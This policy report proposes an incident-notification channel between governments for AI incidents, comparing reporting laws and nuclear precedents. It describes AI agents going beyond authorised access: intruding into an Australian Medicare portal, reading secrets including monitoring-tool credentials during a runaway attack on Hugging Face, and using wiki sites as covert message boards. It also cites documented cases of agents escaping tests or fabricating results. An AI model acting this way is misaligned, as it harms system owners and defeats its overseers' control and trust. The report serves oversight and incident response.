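The four-question test leans towards reporting, as Annex 2 does. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 doubtful AI incidents happen in a year and the other government needs to know about ten of them. If the test performed as Annex 2 did in the study by Edelstein and colleagues, catching 96% of the important events and clearing 38% of the rest, it would catch nearly all ten and produce about 118 unnecessary notices. A stricter test that caught 80% and cleared 90% would catch eight and produce 19 unnecessary notices. The looser test would therefore produce about 62 more unnecessary notices for each additional important incident it caught.

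For a duty officer, extra false alarms are worth handling if fewer important incidents are missed. The nuclear risk reduction centres handled thousands of routine notices a year, and India's silence over its missile showed how dangerous a missed notice can be. But a false alarm about AI can do more harm than wasting an officer's time. It may name a company, reveal an unreleased model or give the rival country's press a story, and each of these gives a government a reason not to report the next incident. A loose test could then catch fewer important incidents than a strict one that officials were willing to follow.

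Which AI incidents a government must report depends largely on the regime's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that published proposals have different and even conflicting goals. Gomez and colleagues escalate cases that build up slowly, such as the sexualised fake images that users of the chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Governments have good reason to cooperate on such cases, but sending an overnight message to a foreign duty officer would not help.

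It is probably better to make unnecessary notices easy to send and handle. A government could report an incident with two yes answers in a short confidential message to the other government's point of contact, which neither would publish. Only events on the fixed list, or those still out of control, would go to senior officials immediately. A government that is unsure could then send the message and withdraw it the next morning, which would be much easier than explaining two days of silence.

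## Getting the report from the AI developer to the government

A government can notify others only of incidents it knows about, and it will usually learn of an AI incident from the developer or not at all. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government did not notice. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, published by the Australian Computer Society's news site Information Age, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a parliamentary committee that Australia might never have found the breach if the company had not written to the affected agency. California, New York, the European Union and China all require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but it is doubtful that any of their rules covered this one.

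### What developers must report

California's SB 53 was the first US state law written specifically for the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter version (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with its RAISE Act. The EU regulates general-purpose models through the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. China has no equivalent reporting law for AI, and its closest rules are those on cybersecurity incidents.

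| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
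| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models, including death, disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
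| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Incidents above a severity threshold, such as a leak of a million people's data or losses of 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; otherwise the provincial internet authority | 1 November 2025 |

China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply to the operator of the network that suffered the incident. A Chinese hospital that loses patient data must report within hours, but a Chinese developer whose agent has broken into a hospital abroad may have nothing wrong with its own network and so, on the most natural reading, nothing to report. The American and European rules do cover the developer, but their reporting thresholds are high, especially in California, where a catastrophic risk means at least fifty deaths or a billion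 dollars in damage, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The same definition limits the law's protection for employees who speak up, so an engineer worried about a lesser intrusion abroad could not count on it.

The EU's code has the most useful reporting trigger for incidents like the Australian one, because it explicitly covers cyberattacks, even when no one is hurt. OpenAI has signed the code. But the AI Act regulates models that developers place on the European market, and it is debatable whether an incident involving an unreleased research model counts.

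### Whether a report can travel abroad

None of the four sets of rules requires the authority that receives a report to tell a foreign government about it, and only the EU's rules clearly allow this.

Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services "may" send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Officials must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Foreign governments are not on the list, and foreign relations in the United States are a federal matter. A report filed in California could therefore reach a foreign government only if the state chose to send it to the federal government and the federal government chose to pass it on. Under New York's law, reports also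 go to state officials, and the law appears not to mention foreign governments.

The 24-hour clause in SB 53 leaves slightly more room for reporting to a foreign authority. When people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". If the people in danger were patients in a Canadian hospital, that authority might well be a Canadian police force. The wording does not exclude foreign police, though California's legislators were surely thinking of American police.

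Article 78 of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides already have an agreement protecting it. Under China's measures, information goes from operators to provincial and then national authorities. Any sharing by the national authorities with other countries is left to diplomacy.

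These laws could still support an international channel if the US and Chinese governments wanted them to. One sentence requiring that every report involving systems abroad go to the national point of contact would close most of the gap.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reprints much of the company's statement. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website on national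 health insurance spending. Services Australia, which runs the site, had left a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, read internal files and write some of its own. OpenAI and the government have both said that the model did not access anyone's medical records.

On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them, with all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

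| Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 17:26 | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
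| 15 September, 18:00 | The portal goes offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

The widely reported figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date the email arrived, 10 September. Using Australian dates for both, the interval is 83 days. Detection took 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to decide to tell anyone. The documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August, so detection may have taken a few days less and the decision a few days more.

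No alarm at OpenAI caught the agent in June. The company found the breach by searching billions of past training and testing runs, a review it began only after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Without that unrelated and much more conspicuous incident, it might not have looked. The review has since expanded to about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day on this work, and it has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

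A legal deadline would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, because the clocks in the American and European rules start when the developer discovers an incident or learns of it. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 57 days after the breach, and under California's 15-day deadline by 27 August, 69 days after it. Even a report on 12 August, the day of discovery, would have cut the total delay by only about a third. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

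### OpenAI's explanation

At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the 29 days passed because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected. He said the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he added that it would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

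Services Australia needed to know only that its server had a flaw and that somebody had used it. OpenAI could presumably have reported both facts in August, and the portal stayed online for another month. Checking first has some value, since a vague warning to a foreign ministry wastes people's time, but the aviation rules forbid a government to hold back a notice because some details are missing.

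The message was also unreliable, despite the extra month. In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. But the statement that IT-Online reprints lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have made an honest mistake and learned this later, but if its staff already had the evidence, the email was misleading. Officials in Canberra repeated the email's claim in a briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, on 18 September, eight days after the email arrived.

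Where OpenAI sent the report was as much of a problem as when. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox where members of the public report flaws in the agency's websites. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, Gallagher said. They treated the message like any other bug report, confirming that the flaw was real, grading the incident as low impact and fixing the server. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September, so someone could have telephoned. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

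On 5 September, a few days before the email, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said such incidents needed more transparency. This followed a press investigation that reported a swarm of its agents had taken over a German site (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, apparently because cases that affect outsiders go on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense while a flaw is still open, and Services Australia itself wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without its agreement. But privately warning the owner does not reveal the flaw to the public.

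The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a technical issue, and that it gave notice within 48 hours in a later case in New South Wales. The later case is a single example, handled under intense public pressure, but it suggests that the decision to notify need not take a month.

The three other Australian cases in OpenAI's statement were less clear-cut. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system, though OpenAI was unsure how much of that data was meant to be public. In New South Wales, a model obtained configuration files and logs through a public crime map. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around the controls and failed. Developers sort through events like these before officials do, so what a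 government learns depends on what the developer's staff decide is worth reporting.

The risk of prosecution could also discourage developers from sharing as much next time. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law, and Albanese said an inquiry would look at possible criminal charges. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A law could prevent prompt reports from being used in a prosecution while still penalising late reporting, much as aviation rules separate safety investigations from court proceedings. Protecting OpenAI from all consequences would be harder to defend, because it reported the breach 29 days after learning of it.

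### Whether Washington was told

There is no public sign that OpenAI told the US government about the breach before it told Australia, or that Washington passed anything on. Published accounts of the documents, the hearing and Albanese's announcement describe dealings between Australian officials and the company. The US government may still have known, since OpenAI could have told American agencies privately, and American and Australian agencies share a great deal of intelligence.

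The United States had no duty to notify Australia. No federal law required OpenAI to report the breach, and neither did SB 53, because nobody was hurt and, as far as is known, the agent had not deceived OpenAI. Under the four-question test set out earlier, the United States would have had to notify Australia, because the agent's action was unauthorised and had effects abroad. But OpenAI would first have had to tell an American official about the breach.

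The 83 days are therefore not strictly an event-to-notice time, because no government is known to have sent a notice. A company reported directly to a foreign agency. This route is shorter than going through two governments, and it took the warning to people who could fix the server, but those people had no instructions to alert anyone else. A developer should probably tell both the system's owner and its own government at the same time, and its government can then notify the other government's point of contact. The extra message takes little effort, and the warning can still arrive through the governments if the owner ignores the email.

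Australia could also require foreign developers to report to it directly. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a requirement would bind companies with staff or customers in Australia. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would already notify Australian authorities within days. A developer that did no business in Australia, such as a Chinese laboratory with no office there, could ignore the requirement, and Australia would again depend on the developer's own government.

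### When the state runs the developer

Private companies build most of the leading models, but governments run some developers. The Falcon models come from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and armed forces develop their own systems. A government could also take over a private laboratory if it decided the work was vital to national security.

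State control might speed up reporting. A private company hesitates to report because it fears lawsuits, lost customers and a lower valuation, while a state laboratory has less to fear from any of these. Its director takes orders from a minister, who can demand the facts without waiting for a parliament to define a "critical safety incident". If the engineers are public employees, the state also knows what they know and cannot claim ignorance. Had that been so in the Medicare case, the government itself would have been silent for the 29 days.

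The opposing argument is that a state-run developer will inform its own government quickly but foreign governments late, because notifying them means accepting blame. A government that reports a private company's failure can fault the company, as Albanese did. When a state laboratory fails, the officials who decide whether to notify other governments would have to admit their own mistake or that of their superiors. They also control what outsiders can find out. An official who reveals a classified incident may go to prison, whereas an employee who talks to a journalist about a private company may lose their job.

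These arguments are compatible, because one is about the operator's report and the other is about the government's decision to notify. Chernobyl supports both, since the Soviet government had reports on the day of the explosion but told no other country for almost three days. After the Nyonoksa explosion, Rosatom took two days to acknowledge the deaths of its staff.

Both of those cases come from Moscow, and an authoritarian government might have hidden a private company's accident just as readily. But Britain, a democracy, also withheld information about a nuclear accident. In October 1957 a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale in north-west England, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, operated to make plutonium for weapons. The authorities banned the sale of local milk within days, so they did not conceal the danger for long, but the government withheld some of what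 the inquiry found about the causes. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that the findings would harm his efforts to secure closer nuclear cooperation with the United States, so he published an edited account. The full report came out thirty years later.

In December 1995, sodium coolant leaked and burned at Monju, an experimental Japanese reactor owned by a state corporation. Managers released an edited video that made the damage look minor. The deception was exposed within weeks, partly because officials from Fukui prefecture, who were independent of the corporation, had seen the damage inside the building themselves.

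Private operators have also concealed safety problems. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. A former engineer at one of its contractors had alerted the regulator two years earlier. Yet in March 2011, within an hour of the earthquake, the company told Japanese officials that the plant had lost power. Japanese law required an immediate report, and nobody could have hidden the disaster.

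The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal corporation that operates seven reactors, is the best evidence that state ownership need not keep incidents secret. It answers to another federal body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which requires every plant, public or private, to report within an hour of declaring an emergency. In 2020 the NRC publicly proposed a fine of about 900,000 dollars against the corporation over events at its Watts Bar plant in 2015, including inaccurate information that staff had given to inspectors.

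A few well-known cases cannot show how state-run operators behave in general, especially since successful cover-ups never enter the record. But these cases suggest that ownership matters less than whether someone outside the operator's chain of command can learn the facts and act on them. A state can order its own laboratory to disclose an incident only if someone with the authority to give the order knows about it. Military AI would be the hardest case, because an armed force may not tell even its own government's civilian officials, as happened with the SARS patients in China's military hospitals.

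### An inspector inside the state

It could help to have an independent inspector, rather than whoever caused the incident, decide whether to notify. The United States has something close to this for its nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at plants owned by the Department of Energy. The board's staff hold security clearances, some work permanently at the largest sites, and the board publishes unclassified weekly reports on what they find. This shows that an outsider can inspect secret work and still inform the public about accidents. However, the board can only make recommendations, and in 2018 the department issued an order restricting its access to information and sites. Congress wrote stronger access rights into law the following year.

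A state-run AI developer would have to report incidents to such an inspector at the same time as to its own superiors. The inspector would need access to the developer's logs without asking permission, and authority to tell the national point of contact that an incident meets the trigger. A minister could still forbid the notice, but should have to do so in writing. Fear of secrecy law would be less of an obstacle if the government decided beforehand which basic facts about an intrusion its officers may send abroad without further clearance.

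The inspector would have to be independent in practice. The Soviet Union had a nuclear inspectorate when Chernobyl exploded, but it had little power over the ministries that built and ran reactors. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. When the contractor's engineer reported the falsified records, the agency revealed his identity to the company he was accusing. An AI inspectorate inside a defence ministry or a ministry for industrial growth would face the same pressures.

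Even an independent inspector could do little about slow detection. OpenAI is using around 7,000 processors to search its own past runs, and a public inspectorate with a few dozen staff could not repeat that work. The inspectorate could, however, require the developer to monitor agents as they run, and test the alarms by staging an agent's escape without warning the developer.

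## What an AI incident message should contain and how fast it should go

When a developer reports an incident to its government, a duty officer has to turn the report into a message that foreign officials can act on. The nuclear convention separates a bare first message from later details, and the same division suits AI incidents. A first notice of eleven short fields could go out within hours. The details would take days or weeks, because engineers need that long to work out what an AI agent did.

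### How the account of one incident changed

The public account of the intrusion at Hugging Face took more than six weeks to settle.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies disclosed | Days since 11 July, when the attack reportedly began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, and is still checking customer data | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible, but not what data they reached or for how long | 10 |
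| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline and its findings on customer content | 16 |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects what it had written about the part played by outsiders | 19 |
| 26 August | OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories | 46 |

The Record reported the gaps in the statements of 16 and 21 July, and Axios reported the August figures. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach thinks Hugging Face's first disclosure had the right level of certainty for a first notice. Hugging Face's partners could act on it at once by replacing any credentials they shared with the company. Waiting for the August figures would have delayed this by another 41 days.

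Hugging Face also had to correct what it had said about the length of the attack and the datasets. On 30 July it clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment. A government in the same position will make similar mistakes. Each message should therefore carry a number so that a later message can identify and correct it, and neither side should treat a correction as evidence of bad faith.

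The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems makes the follow-up harder. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An investigator cannot trust logs that an intruder could reach without checking them. Follow-up information should state which records each finding rests on and whether the agent could have altered them.

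### The eight items of Article 5, translated

Article 5 of the nuclear convention, in the Centre for International Law's text, lists eight items for the second stage. All but the items on weather and predicted behaviour have a workable AI counterpart.

1. The time, location and nature of the accident. The time is when the system first acted outside what its operator had authorised. Location becomes two fields, one for the country where the system runs and one for the countries whose systems it has reached. For the nature, a short category such as "intrusion" or "help with a weapon" is enough.
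2. The facility or activity involved. This becomes the type of operator and what it was doing, for example testing a model or running a public service. The model's name looks like the obvious equivalent of a reactor's name, but the receiver can defend itself without it.
3. The assumed or established cause, and the foreseeable development. The cause may be a faulty setting, a person's instruction, or behaviour that nobody asked for, and establishing which may take weeks. The foreseeable development comes down to two facts that matter immediately: whether any copy is still running, and what access it still has.
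4. The general characteristics of the release. Quantity and composition become the number of agents, the number of systems they entered and the kinds of data they copied. The convention also asks for the "effective height" of a release, which affects how far the wind carries it, and this has no AI counterpart.
5. Current and forecast weather and water conditions. Forecasters can model where a plume will go over the next 72 hours, but an agent can try any connected computer in the world within seconds. The nearest substitute is a list of the routes it used. At Hugging Face the agents were directed entirely through public services, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the owners of such services can close accounts.
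6. The results of environmental monitoring. The counterpart is what security engineers call indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, file names and account names that show where an intruder has been. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company describes using AI to extract them from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.
7. Protective measures taken or planned outside the site. The operator may have shut the agent down, cancelled passwords or asked a hosting company to cut off a server. The convention has a state describe only such measures of its own. An AI notice should add steps for the receiver, because only the receiver can change the passwords on its own machines.
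8. The predicted behaviour of the release over time. Radioactive material decays at a known rate. An agent can sit idle for a week and start again, and a stolen password works until somebody changes it. The most that engineers can offer is a list of the access that remains open.

Article 5 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no item on intent, since nobody would mistake a leaking reactor for an attack. An intrusion looks much the same in the victim's logs whether a government ordered it or an engineer misconfigured a test, so an AI incident notice needs a field for intent.

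### A sample first notice

In the invented port case, State A's government learned at 20:00 on Monday that an agent under test had entered 40 servers in State B and copied passwords. It then took 20 hours to send a vague message. With a form ready, its duty officer could have sent the following notice an hour after the developer's report and 19 hours after the event began.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
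|---|---|
| Message | First notice, number 1; a real incident, not an exercise |
| Sent | Monday 21:00, by State A's point of contact |
| What happened | An AI agent entered 40 servers at a port in State B and copied passwords |
| Accident or deliberate act | Accident, as far as State A knows; neither the developer nor the government told the agent to enter these servers |
| Began and discovered | Monday 02:00 and Monday 11:00 |
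| Where the agent ran | A data centre in State A |
| Still active | No; the developer shut it down at 11:00 and knows of no other copies |
| How to recognise it | Logins between 02:00 and 11:00 from the two internet addresses listed below |
| What to do now | Change every password on the port's servers and keep the logs |
| Not yet known | The cause; whether the agent left any software behind |
| Next message | By Tuesday 21:00 |

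An officer with an engineer on the telephone could probably complete the notice in fifteen minutes. Only the line on recognising the agent requires technical knowledge, and the officer can send the notice with that line blank.

The "not yet known" field protects both states. It shows State B which questions State A has not yet answered, so State B has less reason to suspect concealment. It also gives State A a dated record of what it did not know, which is useful if anyone later accuses it of withholding the faulty network setting that its engineers had not found when it sent the message.

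The accident line describes what State A knows, so it can be corrected later, and it contains no apology or admission of liability. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, China held the American crew for eleven days while diplomats argued over the wording of a letter of regret. The two governments should agree on the English and Chinese versions of the standard phrases before anyone needs them.

The form suits incidents involving AI agents better than incidents of human misuse. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the September talks also covered groups or individuals who use AI for cyber or biological threats. If a chatbot has helped someone work on a toxin, the receiving country's police and health authorities need to know who and where that person is and what they were trying to make. A second form with those fields would work better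 than a single form with half its lines blank.

### Sorting the content by value and risk

A government is more likely to send information when doing so has few downsides. The ratings here are rough judgments for an incident that has reached the receiving government's territory.

| Content | Value to the receiver | Risk to the sender | When to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the act was an accident | Very high in the first hours | Low for secrets; some embarrassment | First notice |
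| Signs of the agent's activity | High | Low to moderate | First notice if ready, otherwise first follow-up |
| Steps that stop it | High | Low, unless they point to an unpatched flaw | First notice |
| Affected systems | High | Moderate | Summary first, list in the follow-up |
| Cause | Moderate; high if the receiver's developers have the same fault | Moderate to high | Follow-up |
| Lessons from near misses | Moderate, and long-lasting | Moderate | Regular exchange every few months |
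| Test methods | Moderate | Low for general practice, high for detailed hacking or weapons tests | Separate talks |

The accident statement is useful only if the receiver believes it. The signs and the list of affected systems make it more credible, because an attacker that handed over its addresses and the passwords it had stolen would wreck its own operation. An attacker could still hold some back, so a careful receiver would check the supplied signs against its own logs and look for activity they don't explain.

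A list of affected systems can look like the product of espionage. If American officials sent Beijing the internal names of 40 servers in a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would ask how the Americans got them. Truthfully explaining that the agent had recorded the names might not reassure anyone. The developer may also still hold data the agent copied, so the follow-up should state where that data is, who has seen it and when the developer will delete it. The two sides should agree in advance whether the receiver can ask for a copy before the developer deletes the data.

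Sometimes one government learns of a leak on the other side that it could report with almost no harm to itself. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and said the incident had helped Beijing realise how powerful the technology was. A notice describing that data would have been useful to the Chinese authorities without revealing anything about an American model. Small cases like this would be a good way to start exchanging notices.

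Sharing near misses is riskier for the sender because the other side would otherwise never hear of most of them, but outsiders already know about some. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of agents working against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. Officials could start by discussing cases like these, which would reveal little new information.

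Bessent wants to share test methods, and in November he said he expected the two governments to compare how they check advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). General advice on how to isolate a test from the internet would help both countries with little disadvantage to either. But a developer can train a model on the tasks in a detailed hacking test and make it a better hacker. Exchanges of test methods belong in the dialogue, where specialists can spend months on them, not in a channel that duty officers run at night.

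### What governments will keep back

However serious the incident, states are unlikely to tell each other what their unreleased models can do, because a lead in AI has commercial and military value and a rival could use the information to plan its own work. The notice has to describe what the agent did, which reveals some of those capabilities, but it does not need to describe what else the agent could have done.

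The American and Chinese governments will also withhold unpatched software flaws. If an AI agent broke in through an unknown flaw, a full description would let the receiving government fix its own systems and attack others that still have the flaw. The rules in both countries favour secrecy. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and since 2021 Chinese regulations have restricted sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

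A partial solution is to report the flaw to the software's maker and send the other government only a workaround, such as an instruction to disconnect a file-transfer service until a patch is ready. A skilled reader could still infer from the workaround where to look for the flaw. The sender would be betting that the other government would rather protect itself than race to exploit the flaw, which is reasonable when that government's own systems are under attack but less so otherwise.

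An incident message should almost never include model weights. A government can block an agent's addresses and replace stolen passwords without running a copy of the model. Weights would help only in finding the cause of the incident. METR wants independent outside researchers to be able to run the models involved when they investigate incidents, but no government would give a rival the means to run its most capable system.

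### Setting the clock

AI agents can act so quickly that an incident is over before the existing notification deadlines pass. According to early reports, the Hugging Face attack lasted a single weekend, but the company's later reconstruction put it at four and a half days. Suppose an agent escapes at 18:00 on a Friday, its developer discovers this 24 hours later, and the last copy stops at 06:00 on Monday, 60 hours after the escape.

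| Rules | First notice | Latest time in this example | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | "Forthwith" | No fixed time | "Promptly", then at suitable intervals |
| Aviation, Annex 13 | Promptly | No fixed time | Preliminary report in 30 days |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours after assessment, which a state should be able to finish in 48 hours | Tuesday 18:00, hour 96 | "Timely", with no fixed time |
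| Proposal for AI | 8 hours after the developer's discovery | Sunday 02:00, hour 32 | 24 hours after the first notice, then daily until the incident is over; provisional cause in 30 days |

Under the health rules, a state could assess the incident at the expected speed, meet its deadline and still send its notice 36 hours after the agent stopped. The eight-hour deadline would leave the other government 28 hours to limit the damage.

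The developer would have four of the eight hours to report to its government, which would then have four to notify the other government. Both steps have precedents. Chinese cybersecurity rules already give most operators four hours to report a serious incident, and American nuclear plants must report within an hour of declaring an emergency. In 2011, Japanese officials took about three hours to pass on the news of Fukushima Daiichi, even after one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded. Each government would have roughly as long to notify the other as it already gives some companies to report.

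In the United States, the first half has no legal basis. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in Slovenia's *Delo*, notes that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The September accord between the White House and leading AI companies commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is developing ways for companies to report breaches. Until that work is finished, the channel can set a deadline only for the government's part, which is four hours.

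A single deadline for the whole account would work badly whatever its length. Eight hours is too short to establish a cause, so officials would guess or ask for extensions. Thirty days is long enough, but it would give companies a lawful reason to withhold details of the stolen passwords for a month, much as OpenAI spent 29 days checking facts before it wrote to Services Australia. Separate deadlines let an officer send the first notice without waiting for the engineers, who get more time to establish the cause. The main drawback is that some first notices will be mistaken and the sender will have to withdraw them.

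The daily follow-up should continue until every copy of the agent has stopped and the victims have replaced the stolen credentials. Otherwise a sender could stop reporting once it had shut down its own machines, even if stolen passwords still worked in another country.

A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not help if the developer does not know that the agent is its own. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day the attack became public, but realised only on 20 July that the attack and its own runaway test were the same incident. By then, Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

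Both companies are American, so no notice between governments was due. If Hugging Face had been Chinese, the quickest way to find the source would have been for Beijing to ask whether anyone in the United States had lost control of an agent, with the addresses attached. American officials could have asked a handful of laboratories that day. The form should therefore have a second version for the state that suffered the intrusion, with "origin unknown" as an acceptable entry. A reply should be due within 24 hours, even if it only says that the laboratories are still checking.

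### Whether notices give away an advantage

Trump has made clear that he does not want to share American progress in AI with China. The day after Xi's state visit ended, Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) reported that he did not want to "integrate" with China on the technology. He also did not want to govern it jointly with Xi because, he said, this would hurt US companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at an event covered in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. American officials would therefore ask whether each incident notice helps China catch up.

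For most incidents, a notice would add little to what the victim can already see. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions shows far more about their abilities than the sample form would. The notice reveals which country the agent came from and that its developer was testing it at the time, but not how the developer built it.

This reply is weaker when the victim has noticed nothing, because a rival then learns from the notice that a system got past its defences undetected. The receiver most needs the warning in these cases, but sending it also does the sender more harm. Some governments will keep quiet in such cases whatever the form looks like, but a short form with no model name at least makes sending a notice less harmful to the sender.

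Confidentiality matters more for AI incidents than in the nuclear regime. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The nuclear convention lets a sender restrict only its follow-up information. For AI, both the initial message and the follow-up should be confidential, except that the receiver may pass the signs of the agent and the protective steps to whoever runs the affected systems. The port's engineers need the two internet addresses, but they do not need to know which country sent them. Cyber response teams already mark messages with colour labels that set how far a recipient may share them, and the two governments could adopt the same labels.

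### False and forged notices

A government could use the channel to mislead. It might call an attack an accident, or blame a foreign system for damage done by its own. Worse, it might send a false instruction, such as an urgent message to disconnect a power company's control system. An official who followed it could do more damage than the AI agent the message warned about.

To reduce the danger, a notice should contain only plain text, with no software to install or links to open. It should recommend only ordinary protective steps that the receiver's engineers can judge for themselves, such as changing passwords or blocking addresses. A criminal with a good AI system could imitate an official's writing or voice, so the receiving officer should confirm through a second channel that the message came from the other point of contact, as the IAEA does before it publishes a message.

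A government could still lie about intent. But the receiver does not have to act on the claim that the incident was an accident, and can keep checking its logs and keep its forces on alert. The signs are easy to test, often within hours, and if a government were caught sending false ones, nobody would believe its next notice, even if it were true. Losing that trust would matter to a state that expects to have accidents, but much less to one that has already decided on a conflict.

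### Suspicion of motives

Beijing has reasons to see American concern about AI safety as a way of holding China back. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted a Global Times editorial calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling", or extracting, capabilities from American models, an accusation that China's commerce ministry called groundless. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

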